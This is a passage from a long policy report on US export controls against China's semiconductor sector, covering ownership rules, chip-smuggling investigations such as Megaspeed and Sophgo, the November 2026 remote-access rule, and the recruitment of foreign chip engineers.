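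An anonymous source told Reuters that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company. Public records support some of this account. Aishengna registered in August 2023 with capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Its two shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, are both state-owned. Corporate and recruitment records list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same address in Shanghai. Aishengna, its shareholders, SMEE and Yuliangsheng did not respond to Reuters.

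Two lithography companies probably don't share an address by coincidence, but they could be merging or just sharing a workshop. In September 2026 the Financial Times described Yuliangsheng as a SiCarrier spin-off that was building its own machines and expected to finish 12 by the end of the year. TNW notes that this does not match the July account and that nobody has confirmed either one on the record. Both accounts could be partly right if Aishengna took some of Yuliangsheng's engineers and Yuliangsheng stayed in business.

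SMEE and Yuliangsheng, which reportedly supplied the engineers, are both on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security added SMEE in the same rule as PXW, *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*, and added Yuliangsheng two years later. Aishengna was not among the December 2024 additions, although it had existed for more than a year by then. The restrictions on SMEE do not extend to companies that hire its engineers, so a foreign parts supplier that only checks names against the list could miss the connection. The supplier might still need a licence if it knew that its parts would go into chipmaking machines.

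SMEE also spun off AIMES in February 2025, according to TrendForce. If SMEE kept none of the shares, even a rule covering subsidiaries would not apply to AIMES.

### SMIC's neighbouring factories

SMIC's ownership is easier to trace, because it publishes accounts and its main subsidiaries carry its name. Finding out what happens inside its factories is difficult. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC factories joined by a bridge, with an automated track that can carry wafers between them. One made advanced chips and was on the Entity List, while the other officially made only older types and could import far more foreign equipment.

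Patel and colleagues regard the two buildings as effectively one factory. The bridge shows that they can share work, but not how much they do. A wafer could cross it for one difficult step on an imported machine and then return. BIS could determine how much work the buildings share by inspecting production records and machine logs, but it rarely gets such access in China.

SMIC said in 2020 that it made chips only for civilian and commercial customers and had no relationship with the Chinese military. This statement addresses the US government's reason for listing the company, but not the later claim about the bridge.

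In December 2024 BIS added an SMIC research company in Shanghai to the Entity List because the company had acquired or tried to acquire American tools that could support advanced production at companies on the list. BIS also tightened the licensing terms for SMIC and many of its subsidiaries. SMIC itself had been on the list for four years by then and had been able to buy equipment under the looser terms.

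### How the Affiliates Rule works

Before September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches in the same country but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and buy through it until BIS listed that subsidiary too. The Affiliates Rule, as published in the Federal Register (2025), extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50 percent. The US Treasury has long used the same threshold for financial sanctions.

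A company that the rule covers also counts as a restricted owner, so the restrictions can pass down a chain of subsidiaries. In the examples below, A and B are on the Entity List, while X, Y and the city fund are not.

| Ownership | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A owns 30 percent of X and B owns 25 percent | Yes, because their combined share is 55 percent |
| A owns 49 percent of X and the city fund owns 51 percent | No |
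| A owns 60 percent of X, and X owns 50 percent of Y | Yes, to both X and Y |
| A owns 49 percent of X, and X owns all of Y | No, to neither |
| A owns 50 percent of X, X owns 30 percent of Y, and B owns 20 percent of Y | Yes, to both, because X's 30 percent and B's 20 percent add up to 50 |
| The city fund owns all of A and all of X | No, X is A's sister company and not its subsidiary |

Each link in an ownership chain has to reach 50 percent, either alone or together with the stakes of other restricted owners. BIS does not multiply the percentages along the chain, so the rule covers Y in the third example, where A's indirect stake is 30 percent, but not in the fourth, where it is 49 percent.

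In the Shenzhen arrangement, PXW doesn't own SwaySure or Pengxinxu, so the Affiliates Rule would not have covered them even if it had been in force in 2022. Similarly, if BIS listed the memory maker CXMT, its sister company Changxin Jidian, which buys from all five leading toolmakers, would remain unrestricted as long as CXMT owned less than half of it.

The rule fits SMIC much better, because it would cover every factory company in which SMIC holds at least half the shares. It would have covered SMIC's Beijing subsidiary both before and after the 2026 buyout, which raised SMIC's stake from 51 to 100 percent.

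Whether the rule covers a company can depend on exact shareholdings. TNW reports that a Huawei-backed fund bought 37 percent of Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, an optics maker, for about $15 million in 2023, and that Huawei's own investment arm has also invested in the company. The rule would cover Fujian Zhiqi only if the investment arm held at least 13 percent and Huawei, alone or with other listed companies, owned at least half of the fund.

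When listed companies own less than 50 percent of a customer, the rule relies on the seller's judgement. BIS treats a large minority stake or a shared director as a red flag. If the seller knows that a listed company is a shareholder but cannot find out how large its stake is, the seller must resolve the question, find an exemption or apply for a licence. Sellers are liable even for honest mistakes. BIS expected the Entity List part of the rule to bring only about 170 more licence applications a year, perhaps because many sellers would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply.

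A listed company could escape the rule by reducing its stake in a subsidiary to 49 percent. State investors make this easier because they can buy the shares without needing a quick profit or changing how the subsidiary operates. Huawei's 2020 sale of Honor to government-backed buyers was similar, except that Huawei sold the whole business.

### Are the state funds on the list?

BIS can put investors on the Entity List, and in December 2024 it added JAC Capital and Wise Road Capital for helping China acquire foreign chip companies. It did not add Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group or the Big Fund. Unless a later rule has listed them, they can own all of a company without triggering the Affiliates Rule.

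Under an active ownership rule, listing the Shenzhen group would probably have a large effect, because it would cover every company in which the group held at least half the shares, including any it set up later. It would also restrict holdings unrelated to advanced chips, and BIS would need evidence against the group itself.

Listing the Big Fund would not by itself restrict any of the organisations it has invested in, because it has no majority stakes. Sayari, a corporate data company, found that the fund held only minority stakes, in more than 70 companies, and through them had some investment in 2,793 organisations across three layers of ownership. The fund's shares would count only when added to those of other listed owners, as could happen at SMIC, where it is the third-largest shareholder.

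The restrictions do not apply to the fund through its owners either. Sayari found that two companies the United States has designated for helping China's military together own about 10 percent of the fund, far below the threshold.

### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. After US-China trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end date to 10 January 2027, without giving a reason.

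The rule's six weeks in force show little about its effect, especially since a temporary licence allowed some sales to affiliates during that time. The suspension has given listed companies 14 months to reorganise around a threshold whose exact level they know. It also shows that Beijing can weaken enforcement through trade negotiations, even when companies don't hide their shareholders.

### The headquarters test

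For AI chips, BIS uses a simpler test. A seller needs a licence to export advanced AI chips to a company in any country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023, and its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it still applied.

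Sellers had asked because BIS had moved the requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, then announced that it would not enforce that rule. Some Chinese AI companies had apparently bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites one source's estimate that they bought hundreds of thousands of chips this way. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had, so it did little about earlier purchases.

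| Buyer | Affiliates Rule, if active | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese AI company | Does not apply | Licence needed for AI chips |
| Shenzhen factory that a listed company wholly owns | Licence needed for all goods under US jurisdiction | Licence needed for AI chips |
| Unlisted Shenzhen toolmaker that a city fund owns | Does not apply | Licence needed for AI chips, but not for machine parts |

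The headquarters test is easier to enforce because the seller only has to identify the company at the top of the ownership chain. BIS doesn't have to name that company first, and a company can't avoid the test by setting up a new subsidiary. But the test covers only AI chips and computers that contain them, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains. It would not stop Aishengna or SiCarrier from buying foreign parts.

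It can also fail when the ultimate parent is unclear. The guidance gives no ownership percentage for identifying one. A Singapore company with several Chinese minority investors might have no Chinese parent, even if it buys chips mainly for them.

### What registries miss

A shareholder register names the legal holder of each share, who may be a nominee holding it for someone else under a private agreement. A listed company with 51 percent of a factory could put 2 percent in a nominee's name and appear to fall below the threshold. This would be illegal if its purpose was to evade the controls, but investigators would probably need a bank record or an informant to discover it.

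Companies can also control each other by contract. Many Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, have long used contracts to control businesses whose shares they cannot legally hold. A chip plant could similarly agree to make only one customer's designs. In a 2021 job advertisement that Kharon found, Triductor said about 300 of its staff were working inside a leading Chinese chip designer. Triductor's shareholder register would not show that. Shareholder registers also would not show when one company orders chips that end up with another, as reportedly happened when chips that TSMC made for the design firm Sophgo ended up with Huawei.

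Informal direction is the hardest tie to document. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei had "a project management role" in China's effort to build DUV machines. A project manager can decide which supplier works with which factory without owning either one. State owners can also ask their companies to help each other, and may need only a telephone call to do so. An investigator who saw the companies cooperating might be unable to tell whether they were following an order or shared an interest in replacing foreign tools.

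A trade union committee holds about 99 percent of Huawei's shares on behalf of employees, and scholars disagree about whether this makes the company employee-owned or state-owned.

The House committee concludes that chipmaking equipment needs China-wide controls, because Chinese companies can cooperate without any formal link. Such controls would make most ownership tracing unnecessary, but they would restrict factories with no connection to Huawei or the military. They would not stop smuggling, and they would still depend largely on Dutch and Japanese cooperation.

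## Investigations into restricted chips that reached China

Company records can show that two firms have reason to share restricted goods, but proving that they did takes other evidence, such as a bank transfer, a guilty plea or a chip whose maker an engineer can identify. Investigators have proved that restricted chips reach China. They know much less about the Chinese government's role in this trade, and American prosecutors seldom need to prove it, because the seller breaks the law whether the final buyer is a government body or a private company.

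Official findings also differ in strength. An addition to the Entity List requires only reasonable cause. An indictment contains what prosecutors think they can prove to a jury. A guilty plea proves the facts that the defendant admits, which may be only some of those alleged in the indictment. Much of the public evidence on the biggest cases is weaker than any of these, because it comes from press reports that rely on anonymous sources.

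### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) that TSMC had made. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC reported the finding to the US Commerce Department and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, and Huawei said it had not used TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect.

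CSIS later estimated that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two of them, so the orders could have supplied about a million 910Cs. By comparison, the Texas smuggling conviction described below involved perhaps 6,400 chips.

The match between the two designs is strong evidence that dies from Sophgo's order reached Huawei, but it does not show whether Huawei was behind the order from the start or obtained the dies afterwards. When BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, it said that Sophgo and other companies it listed that day were acting at Beijing's behest. BIS did not publish its evidence, and Huawei had an obvious commercial reason to want the dies even without government instruction.

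Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Because the penalty is limited to twice the transaction's value, a penalty that large would imply orders worth at least $500 million.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that puts Nvidia chips in other firms' data centres and rents out the computing power. It started in 2023, won Nvidia's approval within four days and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today.

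Megaspeed's main customer was Alibaba. Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, relays the New York Times' account of the arrangement. Alibaba would commit to renting computing power, and Megaspeed would use that commitment to raise money, buy chips and install them in places such as Johor, Malaysia. Alibaba and its customers then used the chips remotely.

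Much of this may have been legal. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. But the headquarters test has applied to shipments of chips since November 2023. The legality therefore depends largely on whether Megaspeed was renting computing power to a Chinese customer or buying chips on Alibaba's behalf.

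*Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which record $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. One entry is a $2.12 billion deposit from Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, for 615 systems. Another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. If the systems are such racks and the entries don't overlap, the two deals cover about 76,000 chips. But the records don't identify the final users or show any hardware reaching China.

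Two of the Times' sources said that people sometimes smuggled chips meant for these data centres into China. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head. That link alone does not show that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

US officials suspect Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. China's government calls the accusation groundless, and Reuters could not verify it. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) uses corporate records to connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. A former state shareholder is weak evidence that the state directed Megaspeed's purchases, but it would have been a good reason for Nvidia to ask more questions.

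Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) summarises a timeline published by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The two departments promised to act on any criminal conduct that "may have occurred", which suggests the investigation is still open.

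The US government did not blacklist Megaspeed and Apex until 23 November 2026. President Trump suggested that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is right, concern about China's reaction slowed enforcement, much as trade talks led the government to suspend the Affiliates Rule.

### Nvidia's testimony

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not a relative. The board reinstated him 11 days later. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

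Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but on 3 December he told senators he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). The concession is important because Nvidia is the company that knows most about where the chips went, but it was not an admission about Megaspeed.

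Huang told the senators that Nvidia dropped Megaspeed because Megaspeed's staff seemingly "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" during inspections of its data centres. Two days earlier he had been unable to say why the sales stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary, so it is an opponent's selection from 11 hours of questions.

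Nvidia and the government both say the company blocked Megaspeed in June 2025, but Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that he ordered the block in October, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the block was informal in June and became formal in October. Teter also indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that sell its products in Southeast Asia about its later block on companies in Alice Huang's network, in which case that block would have had little effect.

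Nvidia stresses that it acted without being told to. BIS can send a seller an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for a particular customer without publicly listing that customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has asked Commerce for all such letters since January 2025. If investigators suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and BIS sent no letter, it did not use one of its easiest tools.

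### A conviction in Texas and charges in Singapore

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). At $25,000 each, that would be about 6,400 chips. They used false paperwork about the goods and their destination.

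Hsu and the company received $50 million in transfers from China for the scheme. These payments are good evidence that the demand was in China, but the published facts don't connect them to a government body. In a separate Florida case, the indictment describes China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and its military uses for the technology, according to the Justice Department's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology*. Prosecutors include such passages to explain why the chips are restricted, but the passages are not evidence that Beijing ordered the shipments.

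In July 2026, Singapore prosecutors charged four companies over Dell and Super Micro servers that went to Singapore firms and then to Malaysia (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). In November they charged a company director over 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). If each server held eight AI chips, that would be about 7,300 chips. The charges so far are for false representation, meaning lying to buy the servers, so a court doesn't have to decide whether anyone broke American export law or whether the servers ended up in China.

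### The alleged EUV machine

In June 2026, concern arose in the United States that one of ASML's EUV machines had reached China. Such a transfer would matter more than any shipment of chips, but it is the least established of the cases here. ASML has long said that it has never shipped an EUV machine to China, though that would not rule out diversion by an earlier buyer.

An EUV machine would be difficult to transfer secretly because it weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in dozens of containers. ASML has sold only a few hundred, so it should be able to account for each one by serial number. Diversion of parts is more plausible. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine partly with components from older ASML equipment. Such a prototype could also prompt reports of a smuggled machine.

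### What part the state played

The clearest evidence that the Chinese state buys restricted chips comes from its own tenders. Public universities, research institutes and military units often publish what they want to buy and who won the contract. In January 2024 Reuters found tenders showing that Tsinghua University had bought about 80 of Nvidia's A100 chips since the 2022 ban. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, had bought six. A military unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and an H100. A later Reuters review found ten Chinese organisations that had acquired newly restricted chips inside servers.

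These documents show that public bodies tried to buy restricted chips with public money, but they don't show organised smuggling. The quantities are tiny, a winning bid doesn't prove delivery, and some suppliers may have been selling stock they imported legally before the ban. Military buyers can also stop publishing tenders, so a fall in the number of tenders would be weak evidence of lower demand.

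Local governments may support much larger purchases when they approve data centres and supply cheap land and power. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, and that local authorities had approved the projects. Approval doesn't mean that the chips arrived, and people familiar with a US inquiry told Bloomberg they believed there were only about 25,000 restricted chips in all of China.

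Chinese officials have also tolerated the trade in smuggled chips. In 2025, Reuters found about a dozen firms in Shenzhen that repaired banned Nvidia chips, one of which handled up to 500 a month. In October of that year, the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs had begun looking for smuggled AI chips, after mostly letting them in as long as importers paid the duty. The change came while Beijing was pressing companies to buy domestic chips. Customs can apparently obstruct smuggling when the government wants it to, so the earlier tolerance was probably deliberate.

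| Case | Status of the evidence | State's role |
|---|---|---|
| Military and university tenders | Published requests and contract awards; deliveries mostly unconfirmed | Buyer |
| Data centres in western China | Approved plans, as reported | Approver and possibly part funder |
| Open resale and repair of chips | Press reports | Tolerant bystander |
| Sophgo and TSMC | Physical match; Sophgo denies dealing with Huawei | None shown; BIS alleges direction from Beijing |
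| Megaspeed | Open investigation | None shown; alleged ties to intelligence and past state investors |
| Hao Global | Guilty plea | None shown |
| EUV machine | Allegation | None shown |

The state's role is best documented in the cases involving the fewest chips. Commercial demand is enough to explain the larger cases, because Alibaba and Huawei both needed computing power and could pay for it.

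### How many chips were smuggled

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the most widely cited estimate in June 2025. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times later reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its rules in April 2025. At about $60,000 per Blackwell chip, a plausible black-market price at the time, $1 billion would buy around 17,000 chips, an annual rate of about 67,000.

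The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggled shipments investigators find. If the 6,400 chips in the Hao Global case were a fifth of everything smuggled in those months, the total would be 32,000. If they were a twentieth, it would be 128,000. Both shares are guesses, and the court record contains no evidence that either is more likely.

Analysts also count different things. A Chinese company that remotely uses chips in Malaysia gets much the same computing power as it would if they were in China. TSMC's dies for Sophgo would far outnumber the other chips in any estimate that included them. Press accounts of Megaspeed's Nvidia business range from just over $4 billion in chips bought (Stanciuc) to $13.3 billion in contracts (AsiaOne), some of which may never have led to a delivery. Counts based on black-market advertisements may include the same server more than once,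 since several brokers may offer it.

An estimate of about 100,000 restricted chips reaching China each year seems reasonable for 2024 and 2025, but the true number could easily be a third of that or three times as many. Evidence that even a tenth of Megaspeed's hardware had gone to China would raise the estimate considerably.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the weaknesses in both the Megaspeed and Sophgo cases. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to BIS (2026). Lawyers had been waiting for such a rule for some time, so the Megaspeed scandal probably hastened the rule more than caused it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could also help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

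Its main provision covers remote computing. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its AI chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies a "significant" amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H100, so a data centre could rent Chinese companies about 760 H200s, or 95 servers of eight, before the rule applied. The newer Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000, which lowers the limit to about 333 chips, or fewer than five racks of 72.

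That is a low threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score as the H200, so its cluster was 2.7 times the limit. Megaspeed's order for 440 systems would have been about 95 times the limit if they were racks of 72 B200-class chips. An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS counts data centres together if they work together over a network. It counts unconnected sites separately, so a Chinese company could still rent many small clusters to run finished models, though training one large model across them would be hard.

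The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-headquartered companies. BIS would therefore have seen Megaspeed's orders before the chips left the factory. Each application also takes up the time of BIS's few licensing staff.

In January 2025, after the Sophgo discovery, BIS introduced a presumption that an advanced chip is a restricted AI processor unless the foundry can show otherwise, for example through an approved designer or packaging firm. A customer's own account of its chip, which TSMC could accept from Sophgo, is no longer enough. The new rule tightens the presumption by giving foundries fewer ways to overcome it when the designer is not approved, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

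Remote access will probably be the hardest part to enforce. An operator can give a new customer access to thousands of chips in minutes without moving anything across a border. An inspector can count the racks but can't tell from looking at them who is logged in. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires data centres to check their customers for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries. Nominees and private contracts could hide such ties here too.

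BIS has also made claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims open to challenge. Prosecutors would have an easier case against Megaspeed if a court agreed that its kind of business already needed a licence, but a defendant could point to the advice from 2009 and 2014.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't easily remove chips from a building in Johor, so this threat is effective only against operators that want to buy more American chips.

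## Recruitment of engineers from foreign chip firms

In 2019 China's government began an aggressive drive to hire chip specialists working abroad, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Most of these hires are legal, so export controls limit recruitment less than almost any other kind of state support. The US government can block further chip sales to a data centre operator, but it has no similar leverage over an engineer who has already moved to Shenzhen. The effects of recruitment are also hard to measure, because police and court records describe many attempts but few results.

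### Why know-how is hard to control

A modern chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps, each with its own temperature, pressure, gas flow and timing. A foundry keeps these settings in files and can log who opens them. Its engineers also know many things that nobody wrote down, such as which adjustments ruined a batch or what the first signs of contamination look like. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, and engineers take it with them when they change employers.

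An engineer's memory of what failed at a previous employer can be very valuable to a new one. Suppose a team has 12 possible fixes for a defect, only one of which works, and each takes four months to test. Testing them in random order takes 26 months on average. If a recruit remembers that nine of them failed elsewhere, only three are left to test, and the average falls to 8 months. The team has saved a year and a half without anyone copying a file, and a court would struggle to decide whether the recruit had stolen a secret or just used professional experience.

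One engineer usually understands only a small part of a process, and that knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. A rival may also need knowledge held by another company. An ASML veteran may know exactly how a lithography machine uses its mirrors but not how Zeiss polishes them.

### American limits on people

Since October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. The requirement applies to US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, and to anyone inside the United States. "Support" includes delivering or servicing equipment. The main thresholds are 14 or 16 nm and below for processors, 18 nm and below for DRAM, and at least 128 layers for flash memory.

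Within days of the rule, American toolmakers pulled staff out of Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They had to get a licence, change their work or stop being US persons. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, kept his job, and the company's 2024 annual report lists him as a Chinese citizen. The rule can therefore remove experienced people quickly, but it can't stop those who are willing to give up American citizenship.

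Another American rule covers what companies tell their own staff. If a toolmaker in California shows a controlled design to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, and it goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become Dutch counts as Dutch. It also doesn't stop engineers from resigning. An engineer who later explains the design to colleagues in Shanghai may be breaking export law, but BIS would need a witness or a document to find out.

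### The laws in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Most of the engineers China wants are not US persons, so the laws of their home countries matter more.

| Place | Main limits on people and know-how | What usually remains legal |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Chinese companies need approval to operate or recruit; stealing core technology is a national security crime | An engineer takes a job in China |
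| South Korea | Companies need approval to transfer "national core technologies" abroad; leaking them carries at least three years in prison | An engineer joins a Chinese company once any non-compete agreement ends |
| Netherlands | Companies need licences to export controlled technology; a 2025 law widened the crime of espionage | A former employee joins a Chinese company without taking secrets |

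Taiwan has the strictest rules on Chinese employers. It bars Chinese investment in chip design and reviews it in areas such as packaging, according to Reuters' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high tech talent* (2026). A Chinese chip designer therefore has almost no legal way to open an office there. Penalties for theft are much heavier than for unlicensed recruitment. The crime of "economic espionage" carries up to 12 years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about $3.1 million), according to Mao, Yu and Tien (2026) in *Investing In... 2026*.

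The Netherlands relies more on controlling goods and investments. EU export law has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule. In *Beyond Borders*, a July 2026 study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Girardi and Horan find that Dutch export controls and investment screening do not cover knowledge that moves with employees or through suppliers. They also consider the 2025 espionage law insufficient.

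### The state's talent programmes

China's best-known recruitment scheme, the Thousand Talents Programme, began in 2008 under the Communist Party's personnel department and had attracted more than 7,000 people across all fields by 2017. American investigators then began scrutinising its members, and Chinese officials stopped publicising it. In August 2023 Reuters reported that a programme called Qiming, which MIIT oversees, had largely replaced it. Qiming covers sensitive fields such as semiconductors and does not publish the names of its recruits, so outsiders can't count them.

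Government documents reviewed by Reuters list signing bonuses for chip specialists that start at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. Even bonuses this large are a small expense for a state. Paying $700,000 to each of a hundred recruits would cost $70 million, less than a third of the $250 million price of an EUV machine. Research institutes also make their own offers. One in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates and research grants of up to 4 million yuan.

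Joining a talent programme is not evidence of theft. Girardi and Horan write that Beijing expects participants to "bring or steal" research for their new employers. Their example is a former ASML employee who took chipmaking information to Huawei, but they give no evidence that the employee joined one of these programmes.

The party also looks for possible recruits through the United Front Work Department, which cultivates influence among Chinese communities abroad. In *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, Feng and Tatlow (2026) describe a database at Jinan University in Guangzhou on overseas Chinese, and argue that the party uses such work to find chip specialists. Such a database could help recruiters work more efficiently. But an entry would show only that officials had noticed someone, not that the person had accepted a job, and most people are presumably listed just because they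 have Chinese ancestry.

### Liang Mong-song

News reports often use "poaching" for anything from an ordinary job offer to theft. The most consequential known move, that of Liang Mong-song, mostly involved lawful hiring. Liang spent 17 years at TSMC, where he helped lead the development of several process nodes, and left in 2009. He formally joined Samsung in 2011, and TSMC sued.

In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order, won by TSMC, that barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year. He had already been there for four years, and Samsung was mass-producing 14 nm chips slightly ahead of TSMC's equivalent, so the order came much too late to protect TSMC's lead.

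SMIC made Liang its joint chief executive in October 2017. The table compares approximate dates when each company began producing chips in volume.

| Process node | TSMC | SMIC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | About 2021 | 3 years |

Liang wrote a resignation letter in December 2020, after SMIC appointed Chiang Shang-yi as vice-chairman. Chiang was a former head of research at TSMC and had also worked at Wuhan Hongxin. In the letter, Liang said that his team had advanced from 28 to 7 nm in about three years, which would normally take a decade or more. He was arguing about his own standing at the company, and he ultimately stayed.

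The dates suggest that SMIC only kept pace with TSMC, or perhaps gained a year on it, though its volumes and yields were lower. That was still a considerable achievement for a company that could not buy EUV machines. Liang also had about 2,000 engineers and a large stock of imported equipment, so it is hard to say how much later SMIC would have reached 7 nm without him.

### Taiwan's raids on hidden employers

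Taiwan has the largest body of evidence on illegal recruitment. Its justice ministry's Investigation Bureau announces raids in batches. *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers* (Blanchard) covers the March 2025 round, and the Taipei Times (2025) reported the summer round that followed. The August 2026 action involved 330 agents over three weeks.

| Raids announced | Chinese companies | Places searched | People questioned |
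|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 |
| August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 |
| August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

The companies named in August 2026 include the chip equipment maker ACM Research Shanghai and the chip designers Goke Microelectronics and Actions Technology. None immediately responded to Reuters. These are suspicions, and the bureau had filed no charges when it announced the 2025 summer raids.

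*Taiwan's six-year hunt for China's undercover chip labs* (2026) gives the fullest count, based on unpublished figures that Rest of World obtained from the bureau. Since 2020, the bureau has completed 166 investigations of technology companies that allegedly hid ties to China and 67 of trade secret theft connected to China. Rest of World also found court records for 36 of the cases involving hidden ties. All 36 ended in convictions for operating without approval, and 33 involved research or chip design. Edwards (2026) summarises these results in *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions*.

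TechRadar's *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership* says the 166 investigations resulted in 36 convictions, which would be a rate of 22 percent. Because Taiwanese courts publish a case only after a judgment, 36 is a minimum and the true rate is unknown. The earlier figures are also inconsistent. Edwards reports that the bureau raided 100 companies in 2021, whereas the Taipei Times (2022) reported in April that the bureau was investigating about 100 companies and had raided or questioned the owners of another 27. One of these accounts may have confused investigations with raids.

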